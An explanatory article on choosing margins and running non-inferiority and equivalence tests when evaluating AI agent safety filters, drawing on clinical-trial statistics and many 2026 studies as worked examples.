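Medical statisticians disagree about whether intention-to-treat is the best analysis for non-inferiority trials. If many patients do not take their assigned treatment, the two groups will look alike, so many statisticians prefer a per-protocol analysis of only those who followed the treatment plan. European regulators want to see non-inferiority in both analyses. Schumi and Wittes favour intention-to-treat and argue that sloppy trials should be run better. Axelsson points out that patients who complete a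 treatment may differ from the rest, for example by being less ill at the start, which can distort a per-protocol comparison.

The case for counting every run in a safety filter test is stronger than the case for counting every patient in a drug trial. An agent that is blocked has received the full intervention, because blocking is what the filter does, while a patient who stops taking a drug has not.

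Infrastructure failures are harder to classify. If a server fails before the agent begins, the run provides no information about the filter. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes such failures but counts an agent's timeouts as failed tasks. Exclusions can remove many runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out about 27% of runs as infrastructure errors in an analysis of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents.

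Dropping that many runs could hide a loss of several points if the filter affects which runs fail. It could easily do so because it adds calls to another program, which can also fail. The team should therefore report failures separately for each version of the system. *SkillsBench* (2026) does this for agents with and without written instructions called skills. Runs without a scored result made up 1.0% of the total with skills and 0.6% without, and the benchmark scored them as zero. That 0.4-point gap hardly matters beside a 16-point rise in solved tasks, but it would matter more in a close non-inferiority test.

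The unsafe rate has the same problem, since a failed run is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 4.1% of runs failed under one condition and 5.9% under another. The study reports its results with the failed runs dropped, counted as resisting the attack, and counted as carrying it out. A conclusion that holds under all three rules does not depend on how the failed runs are counted.

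Completion needs a separate test even when utility includes every assigned run, because completion can fall while utility stays the same. Suppose another filter prevents enough mistakes to make up for the work it blocks, so that 240 of 400 runs succeed with or without it, but only 320 finish with it. The other 80 now stop partway, perhaps after the agent has sent one of two emails, and someone has to work out what remains to be done.

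A run can also succeed without finishing. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, 11.8% of graded runs that timed out had passed. Completion and utility are therefore related but distinct, and each needs its own non-inferiority test.

Testing completion also guards against safety gains that come only from stopping runs. For example, a filter that stops every run before the first action would reduce the unsafe rate to zero and pass a superiority test. But stopping is sometimes better than finishing with a wrong answer, so a team may reasonably allow a larger fall in completion than in utility.

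### Combining the three claims

Suppose the team will recommend the filter only if it lowers the unsafe rate and is non-inferior on both utility and completion. The team can run each test at the full 5% level because all three must pass, which is also why TOST needs no correction. If any test fails, the whole claim fails, so a large fall in the unsafe rate cannot make up for an inconclusive result on completion.

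The team needs to correct for multiple tests if it would advertise success on any one of the three. If all three claims are false and the tests are independent, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is about 14%. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It divides the error level by three, so a claim succeeds only if its p-value is below 0.0167. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.0167, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure.

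Suppose the p-values are 0.005 for the unsafe rate, 0.03 for completion and 0.035 for utility. All are below 0.05, so a team that required all three claims could recommend the filter. A team that would advertise any success could use Holm's method, but only the unsafe rate would pass, because completion's p-value of 0.03 is above the threshold of 0.025. The same data support the joint claim but not two of its parts because the first team agreed to claim nothing if any test failed, while the second gave itself three chances to claim a success.

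In *CoVeR*, Roh and Han (2026) tested a system that reduces how often a search agent consults an expensive checking model. They planned a non-inferiority test and an equivalence test on each of three datasets, and used Holm's method to correct for multiple testing. Five of the six tests were usable, and all five passed. The correction makes sense if each result counts as a separate finding, but a single claim that required every test to pass would not have needed it.

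Other studies require several results to hold at once. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) requires non-inferiority on two image-generation benchmarks. *Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a controller for biomedical agents, requires a saving in time or steps on at least four of five benchmarks, and non-inferior scores on every benchmark "with a verdict". This last condition leaves a gap, because a benchmark with only one round of runs gets no verdict and so cannot count against the claim. A team that requires all three claims for its filter should treat any claim with a missing result as not shown.

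Requiring every test to pass makes overall success less likely. Three independent tests with 80% power each will all pass only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). For an 80% chance that all three pass, each would need about 93% power. Tests on the same runs are not independent, so the chance that three tests with 80% power all pass could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The lower end is a concern for filters, because if a filter happens to block many actions in one study, the unsafe rate will tend to look better while utility and completion look worse.

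### Benchmarks that cannot detect a loss

All of these tests assume that the benchmark can detect a real loss, an ability medical researchers call assay sensitivity. A study that finds a difference has shown that it can detect one, but a finding of non-inferiority doesn't show this. Kummervold and colleagues note that researchers whose instruments detected nothing would also conclude that the new treatment was non-inferior.

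A saturated benchmark can cause this problem. If the tasks are so easy that the agent almost always succeeds, or so hard that it almost always fails, a filter can barely change the score. The same happens if no task calls for an action that the filter would block. The interval will be narrow and look like strong evidence.

Roh and Han found that, on one dataset, the checking model told the agent to stop so rarely that skipping 93% of its calls changed none of the agent's scores. The difference and both ends of its interval were exactly zero. They had decided beforehand to exclude comparisons with no variation, so they did not count this one as a pass.

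Faults in the study can also make two systems look alike. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial whose randomization goes so badly wrong that half of each group receives each treatment. Such a trial would very probably show non-inferiority, whatever the treatments did. Axelsson warns that poor delivery of a treatment can also hide a real difference.

For an AI team, the equivalent might be a configuration error that leaves the strict filter off in half the runs that should have used it. The filter's true loss of 8 points would then appear as about 4, which is inside the margin. Running more tasks would narrow the interval around the wrong value and make the mistaken verdict more likely.

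The team can address this by including a system it already knows to be worse and checking that the benchmark detects the difference. In medicine, this comparison can be a placebo group, which the European Medicines Agency recommends where possible, although withholding an effective treatment is often unethical. An AI team rarely has that problem, since the extra runs mostly require computing time.

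The control should reduce utility in a way that the real filter might. For the office agent, the team could run a version of the filter that also blocks every outgoing email. If utility does not fall, the tasks probably do not depend on email, and the benchmark cannot show whether the real filter interferes with email. The control's loss should also be close to the margin, because a benchmark that detects a loss of 40 points may still miss a loss of 5.

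Earlier evidence can sometimes replace a control. Seven of the 16 telemedicine studies used questionnaires that had detected differences in previous research. Relying on earlier evidence is riskier with AI benchmarks, because a test that detected differences between last year's models may be too easy for this year's.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, studied language models in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks. Five router designs scored from 33.9 to 34.7 on perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, and were equivalent within a margin of about 1 point. A standard linear router, used as a control, scored 32.8, clearly outside this range. This control was therefore known to be different, but it was better than the five designs rather than worse.

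Two other designs from the same study are closer to what a safety team needs. There was good reason to expect both to do worse, since one assigned text by a fixed rule and the other used random settings that never changed during training. The fixed rule scored 36.0 and the random settings scored 35.0. The 35.0 was only about 1.1 points worse than the best of the five equivalent designs, which suggests that the measure can detect losses not much larger than the margin. The evidence is limited because each result came from a single training run.

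*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) runs a similar test on 635 rules that models had to turn into workflows. With a 5-point margin, GPT-5.3-chat with added software was equivalent to GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 failed the same test and would have needed a 12-point margin to pass.

A noisy comparison can fail an equivalence test, so failure alone does not prove that a benchmark detected a difference. Here the benchmark probably did detect one. The interval for GPT-5.3-chat was less than 10 points wide, and if the interval for GPT-4.1 was about as wide and reached 12 points, it must have excluded zero. A team that uses a known-worse control should check for this with an ordinary difference test.

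When the team claims only non-inferiority, as it would for a faster filter, the unsafe rate also needs a control. The obvious choice is the agent with no filter. If the agent's unsafe rate is no higher without a filter than with either one, the test probably has too few opportunities for unsafe behaviour to show whether the new filter is as good as the old one.

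## How large a loss to allow on each measure

The approval filter passed its non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points but would have failed with a margin of 4. The team cannot choose the right margin from statistics alone, because the choice depends on how a loss would affect the people who use the agent. These people will also disagree about how large a loss is acceptable. Pater points out that individual patients and doctors may care about differences smaller than the margin a trial's designer chose.

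### Grounds for a margin

The most direct approach is to ask what loss would change the team's decision. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes the smallest important difference in medicine as the threshold below which a result would not change clinical practice. This threshold varies with the disease and the treatment. In a trial of deaths from heart disease, a 5% relative reduction would generally not change practice, but a 20% reduction would. In heart failure, where bad outcomes are common, 15% may be enough. Cancer drugs usually need a larger effect because they are so toxic.

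Axelsson suggests two questions for choosing a margin. Applied to the filter, they are "What is the smallest loss of utility that would make the team leave the filter out?" and "How much lost work is acceptable, given what the filter prevents?"

Users can help answer both questions if the team asks them about extra failures instead of percentage points. An employee who gives the agent 20 tasks a day can picture one extra failure a day, which is a 5-point loss. If employees say they would accept one extra failure a week, or one in 100 tasks, the margin should be 1 point. The team should also consider the total, since Axelsson warns that a difference too small to matter to one person can still matter as a group average. At a company with 5,000 such employees, one extra failure per employee each week adds up to 5,000 failed tasks a week.

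Another approach is to compare the price of a failed task with the harm the filter avoids. Suppose the filter prevents one unsafe action in every 100 runs, an unsafe action costs $100 on average to put right, and a failed task costs $20 of an employee's time. The filter then breaks even at a utility loss of

1 point × $100 / $20 = 5 points

With these prices, the team's 5-point margin is too generous. A filter with a true loss just under 5 points would be worth almost nothing, yet with a large enough study the team would declare it non-inferior. A margin of 2.5 points would ensure the filter keeps at least half its value. The team should also use a cautious estimate of how many unsafe actions the filter prevents. If the true figure could be as low as 0.6 in 100 runs, the break-even loss is only 3 points.

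Prices for serious harms are often guesses. If the average unsafe action cost $1,000 instead, the break-even loss would be 50 points, but few people would keep using an agent if a filter made it fail half its tasks. The break-even loss is therefore an upper limit on the margin, and users may tolerate much less.

Axelsson also recommends that a field judge losses by the same standard as improvements. If researchers call a new treatment's advantage noteworthy, they cannot reasonably call a loss of the same size unimportant. AI developers could easily apply this check. A team that announces a 2-point gain on a benchmark as progress should not call a 2-point loss on the same benchmark negligible when a safety filter causes it.

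### Keeping part of a proven benefit

When a drug trial compares a new drug with a standard one and has no placebo group, too large a margin could also let a drug that does nothing pass as non-inferior. The FDA therefore defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect that researchers can safely assume the standard drug has in the trial. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable, and it cannot exceed M1. A trial that rules out a loss of M1 shows that the new drug has some effect. To show that the new drug keeps enough of the standard drug's effect, the trial must rule out a loss of M2.

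Pater sets the outer limit the same way as M1. The margin should at least be smaller than the lower end of the 95% interval for the standard drug's benefit over placebo. Axelsson describes a widespread guideline that allows no more than half of that lower end. If the lower end from earlier trials is 5 units, the margin under this guideline can be at most 2.5.

This method suits a team that wants to replace its filter with a faster one. Suppose the old filter lowered the unsafe rate from 10% to 4%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 4 to 8 points. M1 is then 4 points, because a new filter that is 4 points worse than the old one might not be preventing anything. Under the guideline, M2 is 2 points.

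For utility, the closest thing to a placebo is whatever people would use instead of the agent. If the agent replaced an older one and its solve rate is at least 6 percentage points higher, a filter that lowers that rate by 5 points would cancel most of the assured improvement. The half rule would set the margin at 3 points, and the approval filter would not pass.

The margin depends heavily on which weak alternative the researchers choose. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* compared the standard method of training image generators, in which an outside judge scored every image, with methods in which outside judges scored only a small share. It based its margins on half the standard method's advantage over training with no outside judge. But training with no outside judge made the generators worse than they had been before training. On one benchmark, the generator Show-o2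 scored 85.9 with the standard method, 85.0 before training and 82.1 with no outside judge.

The study set its margin at 1.9 points, half of the 3.8-point advantage, so a cheaper method could count as non-inferior with a true score just above 84.0, a point below the untrained generator's. If the study had used the untrained generator as its baseline, half the advantage would have been only 0.45 points, so the study's minimum margin of 0.96 points, set to allow for noise, would have applied. The choice of baseline does not affect the study's main result, because its best method, which used outside scores for one image in 16, significantly outperformed the standard method on both benchmarks.

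Requiring a replacement to keep half of a benefit can also be too lenient when the benefit is large. If a filter had lowered the unsafe rate by 40 points, this rule would allow a replacement whose unsafe rate was 20 points higher than the filter's, which no sensible team would accept. In a 2005 guideline, the European Medicines Agency similarly said that a large advantage over placebo does not make large losses unimportant. M1 is therefore best used as an upper limit, with the actual margin based on the consequences of a loss.

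### Borrowing margins from medicine

Margins in clinical trials can look very wide to AI researchers. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, defended a 2-point margin for a detector of AI-generated speech by comparing it with the margins of three clinical trials.

| Trial | What it compared | Outcome | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
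| AMPLIFY | Apixaban and an older treatment for blood clots | Another clot or death | 3.5 |
| CAP-IT | Lower and higher doses, and shorter and longer courses, of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia | Need for more antibiotics | 8 |
| SECOND-LINE | Two drug combinations for HIV | Suppression of the virus | 12 |

The trial whose outcome included death had the smallest of these margins. CAP-IT's 8 points presumably seemed acceptable because a child who needs more antibiotics can usually have them, and because lower doses and shorter courses have their own benefits. These judgements concern particular patients and treatments, so an AI team cannot use them to decide how serious a failed office task or a leaked file is. The team could likewise weigh the outcome against the advantage of the new treatment, but it would have to work out its own numbers.

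A margin can also be smaller than every clinical margin in the table and still be loose. Müller and colleagues found that the detector was right 98.7% of the time for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% of the time for those from the west. They declared the two groups equivalent because the whole interval for the 1.0-point difference lay within 2 points. Yet the detector's error rate was about three-quarters higher for western speakers (2.3%, compared with 1.3%).

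### Utility at high and low baselines

The same margin in points affects an agent that nearly always succeeds very differently from one that usually fails. The next table shows a loss of 5 points at three levels of utility. The middle row describes the agent in the running example, which solves 240 of its 400 tasks without a filter.

| Utility without filter | Utility after a 5-point loss | Share of successes lost | Increase in failures |
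|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| 60% | 55% | 8% | 13% |
| 30% | 25% | 17% | 7% |

The column that matters depends on how people use the agent. Many people will stop checking the work of an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, so twice as many failures could mean twice as many unnoticed mistakes. People who use an agent that succeeds 30% of the time probably check everything already. They use it for its occasional successes and would lose one in six of them.

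A relative margin is a share of the baseline instead of a fixed number of points. If the team allows a loss of 5% of successes, the margin is 4.75 points for an agent with a 95% baseline and 1.5 points for one with a 30% baseline. This protects users of the weaker agent but lets the stronger agent's failures nearly double. If the team instead allows a 10% increase in failures, the margin is 0.5 points for the stronger agent but 7 points for the weaker one, which is nearly a quarter of the weaker agent's successes.

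The team could calculate both and use the smaller. The margin would then be 0.5 points at a baseline of 95%, 3 points at 60% and 1.5 points at 30%. The particular percentages are still a matter of judgement, but this rule avoids the worst results at very high or low baselines.

A relative margin depends on the baseline, which is itself an estimate. To account for uncertainty in both results when testing for a loss of 5% of successes, the team can score each task as the result with the filter minus 0.95 times the result without it, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The filter passes if the lower end of the interval for the average score is above zero. For the approval filter, the average is 1.0 point, but its 90% interval runs from −1.7 to +3.7, so the filter would not pass.

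### Rare unsafe actions

A margin in percentage points can be too loose for the unsafe rate when the baseline is low. If the old filter lets through unsafe actions in 1% of runs, a margin of 2 points would allow a replacement with a rate just under 3%, nearly three times as high. At a baseline of 20%, the same margin would allow a relative increase of only about 10%.

A ratio margin avoids this by limiting how many times higher the unsafe rate may be. With a ratio margin of 1.25, the upper end of the interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one has to be below 1.25. A baseline of 1% could then rise to at most 1.25%, or 125 unsafe runs in 10,000 instead of 100.

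Ratios are hard to estimate when events are rare. Suppose the team does 400 separate runs with each filter, and four are unsafe in each set. The observed ratio is 1, but its 90% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.2. If the counts stayed equal, the team would need about 109 unsafe runs per filter to bring the upper end below 1.25. At a 1% unsafe rate, that takes nearly 11,000 runs per filter.

Ratios can also exaggerate trivial differences. A rise from 1 to 2 minor mistakes in 100,000 runs doubles the rate, but few users would care. One solution is to require both kinds of margin. For example, the AMPLIFY researchers required the upper limit for the relative risk to be below 1.8 and the upper limit for the difference to be below 3.5 points.

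Neither kind of margin accounts for how serious the unsafe actions are. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the old filter lets through eight minor errors, such as sending a draft to the wrong colleague, and the new one lets through four minor errors and one deletion of a customer database. The unsafe rate falls from 0.8% to 0.5%, but most people would consider the new filter worse. If the team weights a minor error at 1 and a deleted database at 100, the total harm rises from 8 to 104.

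Weighting errors by severity makes the comparison more realistic, but people can disagree about the weights, and a single severe event can decide the result. Separate limits for each level of severity are probably easier to defend. The team might use a ratio margin for minor errors and set a maximum rate for severe ones, regardless of the old filter's rate.

Even when the team sees no severe events, it has not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for the rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which for large n is approximately

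p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a team sees no unsafe event in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. After 300 runs without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent doing 10,000 tasks a day would take about 100 unsafe actions a day. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 runs without an event. A single event in 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

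The rule applies to any search for rare errors. *Operon-S1* created training tasks and independently recomputed the answers to 200 of them. It found no errors and reported a one-sided upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate, which is 3 divided by 200.

The calculation holds only if the runs are independent. If the team runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent tends to behave the same way each time it sees a task, the 300 runs may provide little more information than 30 independent runs, for which the upper limit is almost 10%.

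### The cost of a stalled run

A run that does not finish already counts as a failed task under utility. The margin on completion should therefore reflect only the additional harm from stopping partway, which depends on what the agent was doing. If the agent stops before taking any action, an employee can start again, which takes much less work than sorting out a half-finished task.

Suppose the team is willing to spend an extra hour of employees' time sorting out stalled runs for every 100 runs. If the average stalled run takes 10 minutes to sort out, the margin on completion is 6 points. If it takes 30 minutes, the margin is 2 points. The team can estimate the average by looking at where runs stop. The margin should be wider for a filter that usually blocks the first action than for one that usually blocks the last.

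Failures can also waste far more than employees' time. *Operon-S1* notes that a wrong judgement in a computational task requires a rerun, while one about a laboratory protocol wastes reagents, instrument time and an experimental cycle. A run that stalls partway through a laboratory procedure could waste the same things, so the margin on completion should be much smaller for laboratory tasks.

In earlier runs that *Operon-S1* analysed, five tasks to redesign a gene's sequence ran out of time and scored zero. In four of them, the agent had produced a valid answer within six minutes but kept working until the limit. If the team's software saved such answers, a stalled run would lower the score less, and the team could reasonably allow more stalled runs.

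### Margins derived from noise

Some AI researchers calculate margins from the noise in their measurements instead. To decide whether its controller harmed an agent's scores, *Operon-S1* used the formula

margin = 2.8 × σ / √R

where R is the number of times the researchers ran the whole benchmark without the controller, and σ is the standard deviation of the average score across those rounds. The constant comes from calculations of statistical power. It is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Researchers normally use it to work out what difference a study could detect. *Operon-S1* explains this origin and uses the result as a margin instead, without arguing that smaller losses would be harmless.

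One argument for the formula is that users already live with this much variation. If an agent's score moves by 2 points from one round to the next, users may not notice a further loss of 2 points. However, random ups and downs tend to cancel over thousands of tasks, while a loss caused by a filter does not.

The main objection is that noisier measurements get wider margins. In *Operon-S1*, the margin was 0.23 points on SeqQA, a set of questions about biological sequences. The same formula gives about 2.6 points on protocolqa2, where the agent diagnoses faults in laboratory protocols. The margin is more than ten times wider on protocolqa2, even though mistakes there have worse consequences by the study's own account.

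The formula also gives teams a reason to run fewer baseline rounds, because each extra round shrinks the margin and makes the test harder to pass. If σ is 2 points, the margin is 4.0 points with two baseline rounds, 2.5 with five and 1.3 with twenty.

A margin based on noise can also be too strict. The SeqQA margin was tiny because two baseline rounds happened to get nearly the same overall score, even though 2.2% of the tasks changed result between rounds. If those changes were independent across the 600 tasks, σ would typically be about 0.4 points instead of the measured 0.1, and the margin would be about 0.85 points.

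*Operon-S1* included a control that ran the new software but never intervened, so the agent should have performed as before. The control passed on only one of the five benchmarks where the study could determine pass or fail. On SeqQA, it scored 0.4 points higher than the baseline but still failed because the lower end of its interval was −0.5.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* uses noise only to set a minimum margin. Its margin is half the standard method's advantage or two standard errors of the untrained generator's score, whichever is larger. The minimum is meant to prevent an implausibly tight margin when the standard method's advantage is small. Half the advantage was larger in all four cases, so the minimum had no effect.

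The rule could still set too wide a margin in another study. Suppose the standard method's advantage were only 1 point and the standard error were 1.35 points, as it was for one of the generators. The margin would be 2.7 points, which is larger than the whole advantage (called M1 in drug regulation), so a method could lose all of that advantage and still pass.

Müller and colleagues also cite noise to defend their 2-point margin. When they split smaller groups of recordings at random, some intervals extended beyond 2 points. This shows that passing the test was not automatic, but not that a 2-point difference is harmless.

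If the margin that users need is smaller than the noise, the team should run more tasks or accept an inconclusive result. Widening the margin would make the filter look acceptable, but the loss would matter just as much to users.

### Losses that add up

A margin that is reasonable for one intervention may be too large for several. Axelsson describes a concern critics call "biocreep", in which the effect judged good enough shrinks over a series of trials. If treatment B is non-inferior to A, and C is non-inferior to B, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin.

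AI safety teams have this problem whenever they add one safeguard on top of another. Suppose a team adds an input filter, an approval filter, a memory screen, a round of safety training and an output check, and tests each against the system as it stood just before. If each lowers utility by 1.9 points and passes with a margin of 2 points, the team could truthfully report five non-inferior results even though utility has fallen from 60% to 50.5%.

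That is close to the worst case, because an intervention with a true loss of 1.9 points would pass only about 7% of the time with 4,000 tasks and as many changed results as in the running example. Smaller losses are the more realistic danger. An intervention with a true loss of 1 point would pass about 60% of the time, and five of those would lose 5 points in total.

Losses can also accumulate when a team repeatedly replaces one safeguard. With a ratio margin of 1.25, five successive filters could each be slightly less safe than the last and still pass, leaving the unsafe rate at about three times its original level (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05).

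*Operon-S1* has a rule that could allow this kind of drift. To be accepted, a retrained version of its controller must improve on the previous version on questions where a simple set of rules scores 95% or less. On the other questions, accuracy may fall by up to 1 point per version, so ten versions could lose 10 points on such a question. The three trained versions in the study, however, improved on every question tested.

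The team can prevent this by choosing a total margin for all its safeguards and, each time it adds one, testing the whole system against the agent with no safeguards. With a total margin of 5 points, a filter that lowers the score by 3 points leaves little room for the next one, so the team has to decide which safeguards are worth the loss. This method also handles overlap correctly, because a task blocked by two filters counts as only one lost task. When the team changes the underlying model, it should run the new model without safeguards to get a new baseline. Otherwise, improvements in the model could hide losses caused by the safeguards.

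## Fixing the margin and the analysis before seeing data

The team with the approval filter chose its 5-point margin before it ran any tasks. Suppose it had run the 400 tasks first, seen a 90% interval from −4.7 to +0.7 points, and then announced a margin of 5. The p-value would still be 0.035, but passing the test would mean very little, because the team would have chosen a margin it knew the data would satisfy.

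### The smallest passing margin

Any set of results will pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. TOST succeeds when the whole 90% interval lies between −δ and +δ, so the margin only has to exceed whichever end of the interval is further from zero:

smallest passing margin = |d| + z × SE = 2.0 + 1.645 × 1.655 ≈ 4.7 points

Such a margin exists however bad the filter is, so a team that chooses its margin after seeing the data can always pass the test. For example, the much stricter filter, whose interval ran from −10.2 to −5.8, would pass with a margin of 10.5 points.

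Few teams would go that far, but a team might have a margin of 5 points in mind and settle for 8 if it had to, which makes its real margin 8. If the filter truly lowers utility by 5 points, a study of 400 tasks would pass about 5% of the time with a margin of 5 and about 57% with a margin of 8. Readers would see only the margin the team finally used.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) chose their margin after they had the results, and said so. They shifted models' internal activity along a particular direction to make the models propose more or fewer unsafe tool calls. They found this direction using examples of unsafe behaviour from either the model itself or a compressed copy of it. The effects did not differ significantly between the two sources, and they correctly noted that this established neither superiority nor equivalence.

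A reviewer then suggested a margin of 7 points. All five comparisons passed with 98% intervals, which were used to allow for the five tests. The interval that reached furthest from zero ran from −5.5 to +1.8 points, so that comparison would have failed with a margin of 5 points. Bonás and colleagues labelled the analysis exploratory and stated that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible. They were less careful in their conclusion, where they wrote that the two kinds of direction act alike and cited only the largest observed difference, 1.8 points.

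The margin was also too wide for one model, Ministral-3-8B. The direction found from the model's own examples raised its unsafe rate by 6.3 points in one setting and lowered it by 6.0 in another. A direction with no effect would differ from this one by only about 6 points, so with enough data it could pass the equivalence test. The intervals are more useful here than the pass-or-fail result because they rule out differences above 3.4 points in the first setting and 1.1 in the second.

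### Reporting the bound openly

A team can legitimately report the smallest passing margin as a finding, but not as a standard it set. "We can rule out a loss of more than 4.7 points" is valid at the 5% level even if the team thought of it after seeing the data, because statements calculated this way are wrong in at most 5% of repeated studies. Claiming that "the filter preserves utility" also requires a judgement that a loss of 4.7 points is too small to matter, and that judgement cannot come from the data.

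In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a research pipeline switches to a newer version of the language model that scores its proposals. In one test, they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether this would close the gap between the two versions' scores. The gap changed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded a change of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang call the 0.143 figure an exclusion bound and explain that it does not establish equivalence in the strict sense, because they took the margin from the data.

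An exclusion bound can also show that a study established very little. In a smaller test on 33 proposals, Zhang and Yang could rule out only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more. Their appendix says that readers should treat this result as inconclusive, although the main text calls it "null".

With enough data, the bound can be very tight. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight language models whether someone had altered their internal computation. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives an altered run a higher score than an untouched one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 paired trials the models reached about 50.07%, and an equivalence test excluded an advantage over guessing of 0.15 percentage points or more. Readers learn much more from this bound than from "not significantly better than guessing".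 The test's p-value was below 0.0001, so a tighter margin would also have passed at the 5% level.

A bound applies only to the measure used to establish it. For example, one of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence could be used to distinguish altered from untouched runs with an AUROC of 64.7%.

The team needs its own margin even if readers can compare the bound with theirs, because most readers have no margin in mind and will rely on the team's description of the result. The people who know the consequences of a failed task should decide how large a loss is acceptable, and they can do this most fairly before they know which margin would favor the filter.

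### A fixed margin and a bound together

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) audited systems in which language models cooperate by passing each other their KV caches (the stored calculations a model builds up as it reads) instead of text. LatentMAS's developers had reported that their system achieved an average gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text, and credited the gain to the content of the caches. Cheng and colleagues tested this by swapping in caches from different questions, which should lower accuracy if the content matters.

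The margin was set at 2.8 points, to match the claimed gain, before any results were seen. The paper also reports the smallest margin that each comparison with the Qwen3 models would have passed, and the table adds the same figure for Mistral-Nemo. A positive difference means that the right cache gave higher accuracy.

| Model | Test questions | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Smallest passing margin | Equivalent at 2.8? |
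|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Science | −0.04 | −0.66 to +0.58 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.00 | −0.98 to +0.98 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | −0.44 | −1.06 to +0.18 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | −0.36 | −1.08 to +0.36 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | +0.20 | −1.19 to +1.59 | 1.59 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +1.52 | +1.08 to +1.96 | 1.96 | Yes |
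| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | +0.40 | −1.34 to +2.14 | 2.14 | Yes |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Mathematics | −1.12 | −2.55 to +0.31 | 2.55 | Not established |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Science | −0.88 | −2.74 to +0.98 | 2.74 | Not established |

For a reader who cares about differences of 1 point, the table shows that only two of the nine comparisons would pass at that margin. An "equivalent" result in this study means that cache content contributes less than LatentMAS's makers had claimed, but not that it contributes nothing. On mathematics, for example, the right cache gave Qwen3-4B a statistically significant advantage of 1.52 points, more than half the claimed gain.

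Cheng and colleagues reported that they had not established equivalence for the two Mistral-Nemo results, although both intervals lie inside the margin and the p-values were 0.033 and 0.046. Their plan required Holm's correction, under which the smaller p-value had to be below 0.025. They also kept their planned unit of analysis, counting each run through 500 questions as one observation. Counting all 2,500 answers separately would have produced narrower intervals, but they argue that it would have ignored real variation between runs. Switching after they knew which results had failed the test would also have been a way of selecting the outcome.

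### What the plan should contain

A pre-registration is a record of these choices, written before researchers see the data. Choices other than the margin can also change the verdict.

| Choice | Plan for the approval filter | Why the team should fix it early |
|---|---|---|
| Measures and scoring | Utility, unsafe rate and completion, with the scoring program and the list of unsafe actions | A different scoring rule can move a result by many points |
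| Margins | 5 points on utility and 6 on completion; the unsafe rate must fall | Every interval fits some margin |
| Error level α | 5% for each test, and all three must pass | A p-value of 0.035 passes at 5% but not at 2.5% |
| Unit of analysis | One task, run once with the filter and once without | Counting repeated runs as separate tasks can make the interval too narrow |
| Failed runs | Blocked runs, crashes and timeouts count as failures; the team repeats both runs if a server fails before the agent starts | Leaving out unfinished runs turned the strict filter's 8-point loss into a 5-point gain |
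| Sample size and stopping | 400 tasks, analysed once at the end | Stopping at a lucky moment raises the error rate |
| Interval | The paired formula at 90%, and an exact method if very few results change | Different methods can disagree in small studies |

The plan should also specify the wording for each possible result. If the whole interval for utility lies above −5 points, the team will write "We can rule out a loss of 5 points or more." If the interval includes −5, it will write "We cannot tell whether the loss is as large as 5 points." If the whole interval lies below −5, it will write "The filter lowers utility by more than 5 points." Without agreed wording, a team could easily describe the second result as "no evidence of a meaningful loss". Cheng and colleagues had also planned for a mixed result, so they could describe Qwen3-4B's mathematics result as equivalent within the margin,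 with a small advantage.

A good plan covers the problems that are likely to arise and affect the analysis. When one of Cheng and colleagues' runs ran out of memory, their plan called for replacing the whole run before looking at any results, so they did not have to decide which parts to keep.

The team can keep a log of changes it did not plan for. Zhang and Yang worked in six stages, freezing their settings, prompts and analysis code at each stage before the models scored anything. They recorded 17 amendments, each before seeing the results it affected, and published a list of every test, including the ones that failed.

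### Adding tasks until the interval fits

A team that adds tasks only after its interval comes out slightly too wide gives itself extra chances to pass, because it can stop as soon as the filter looks good enough by chance. Planning 800 tasks from the start instead of 400 improves the study without this problem.

Suppose the filter lowers utility by exactly 5 points, so that it should pass a single test only 5% of the time. The team tests it after 400 tasks and, if it fails, runs another 400 and tests all 800 together. This raises the chance that the filter passes to about 8%. With up to five tests, one after every 400 tasks, the chance is about 13%. If the team kept adding tasks and retesting indefinitely, the filter would eventually pass, because random variation would at some point put the interval inside the margin.

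Early results can mislead in ordinary difference tests too. Zhang and Yang looked at one comparison after nine proposals and found a seemingly significant effect, which disappeared in the full planned sample of 20.

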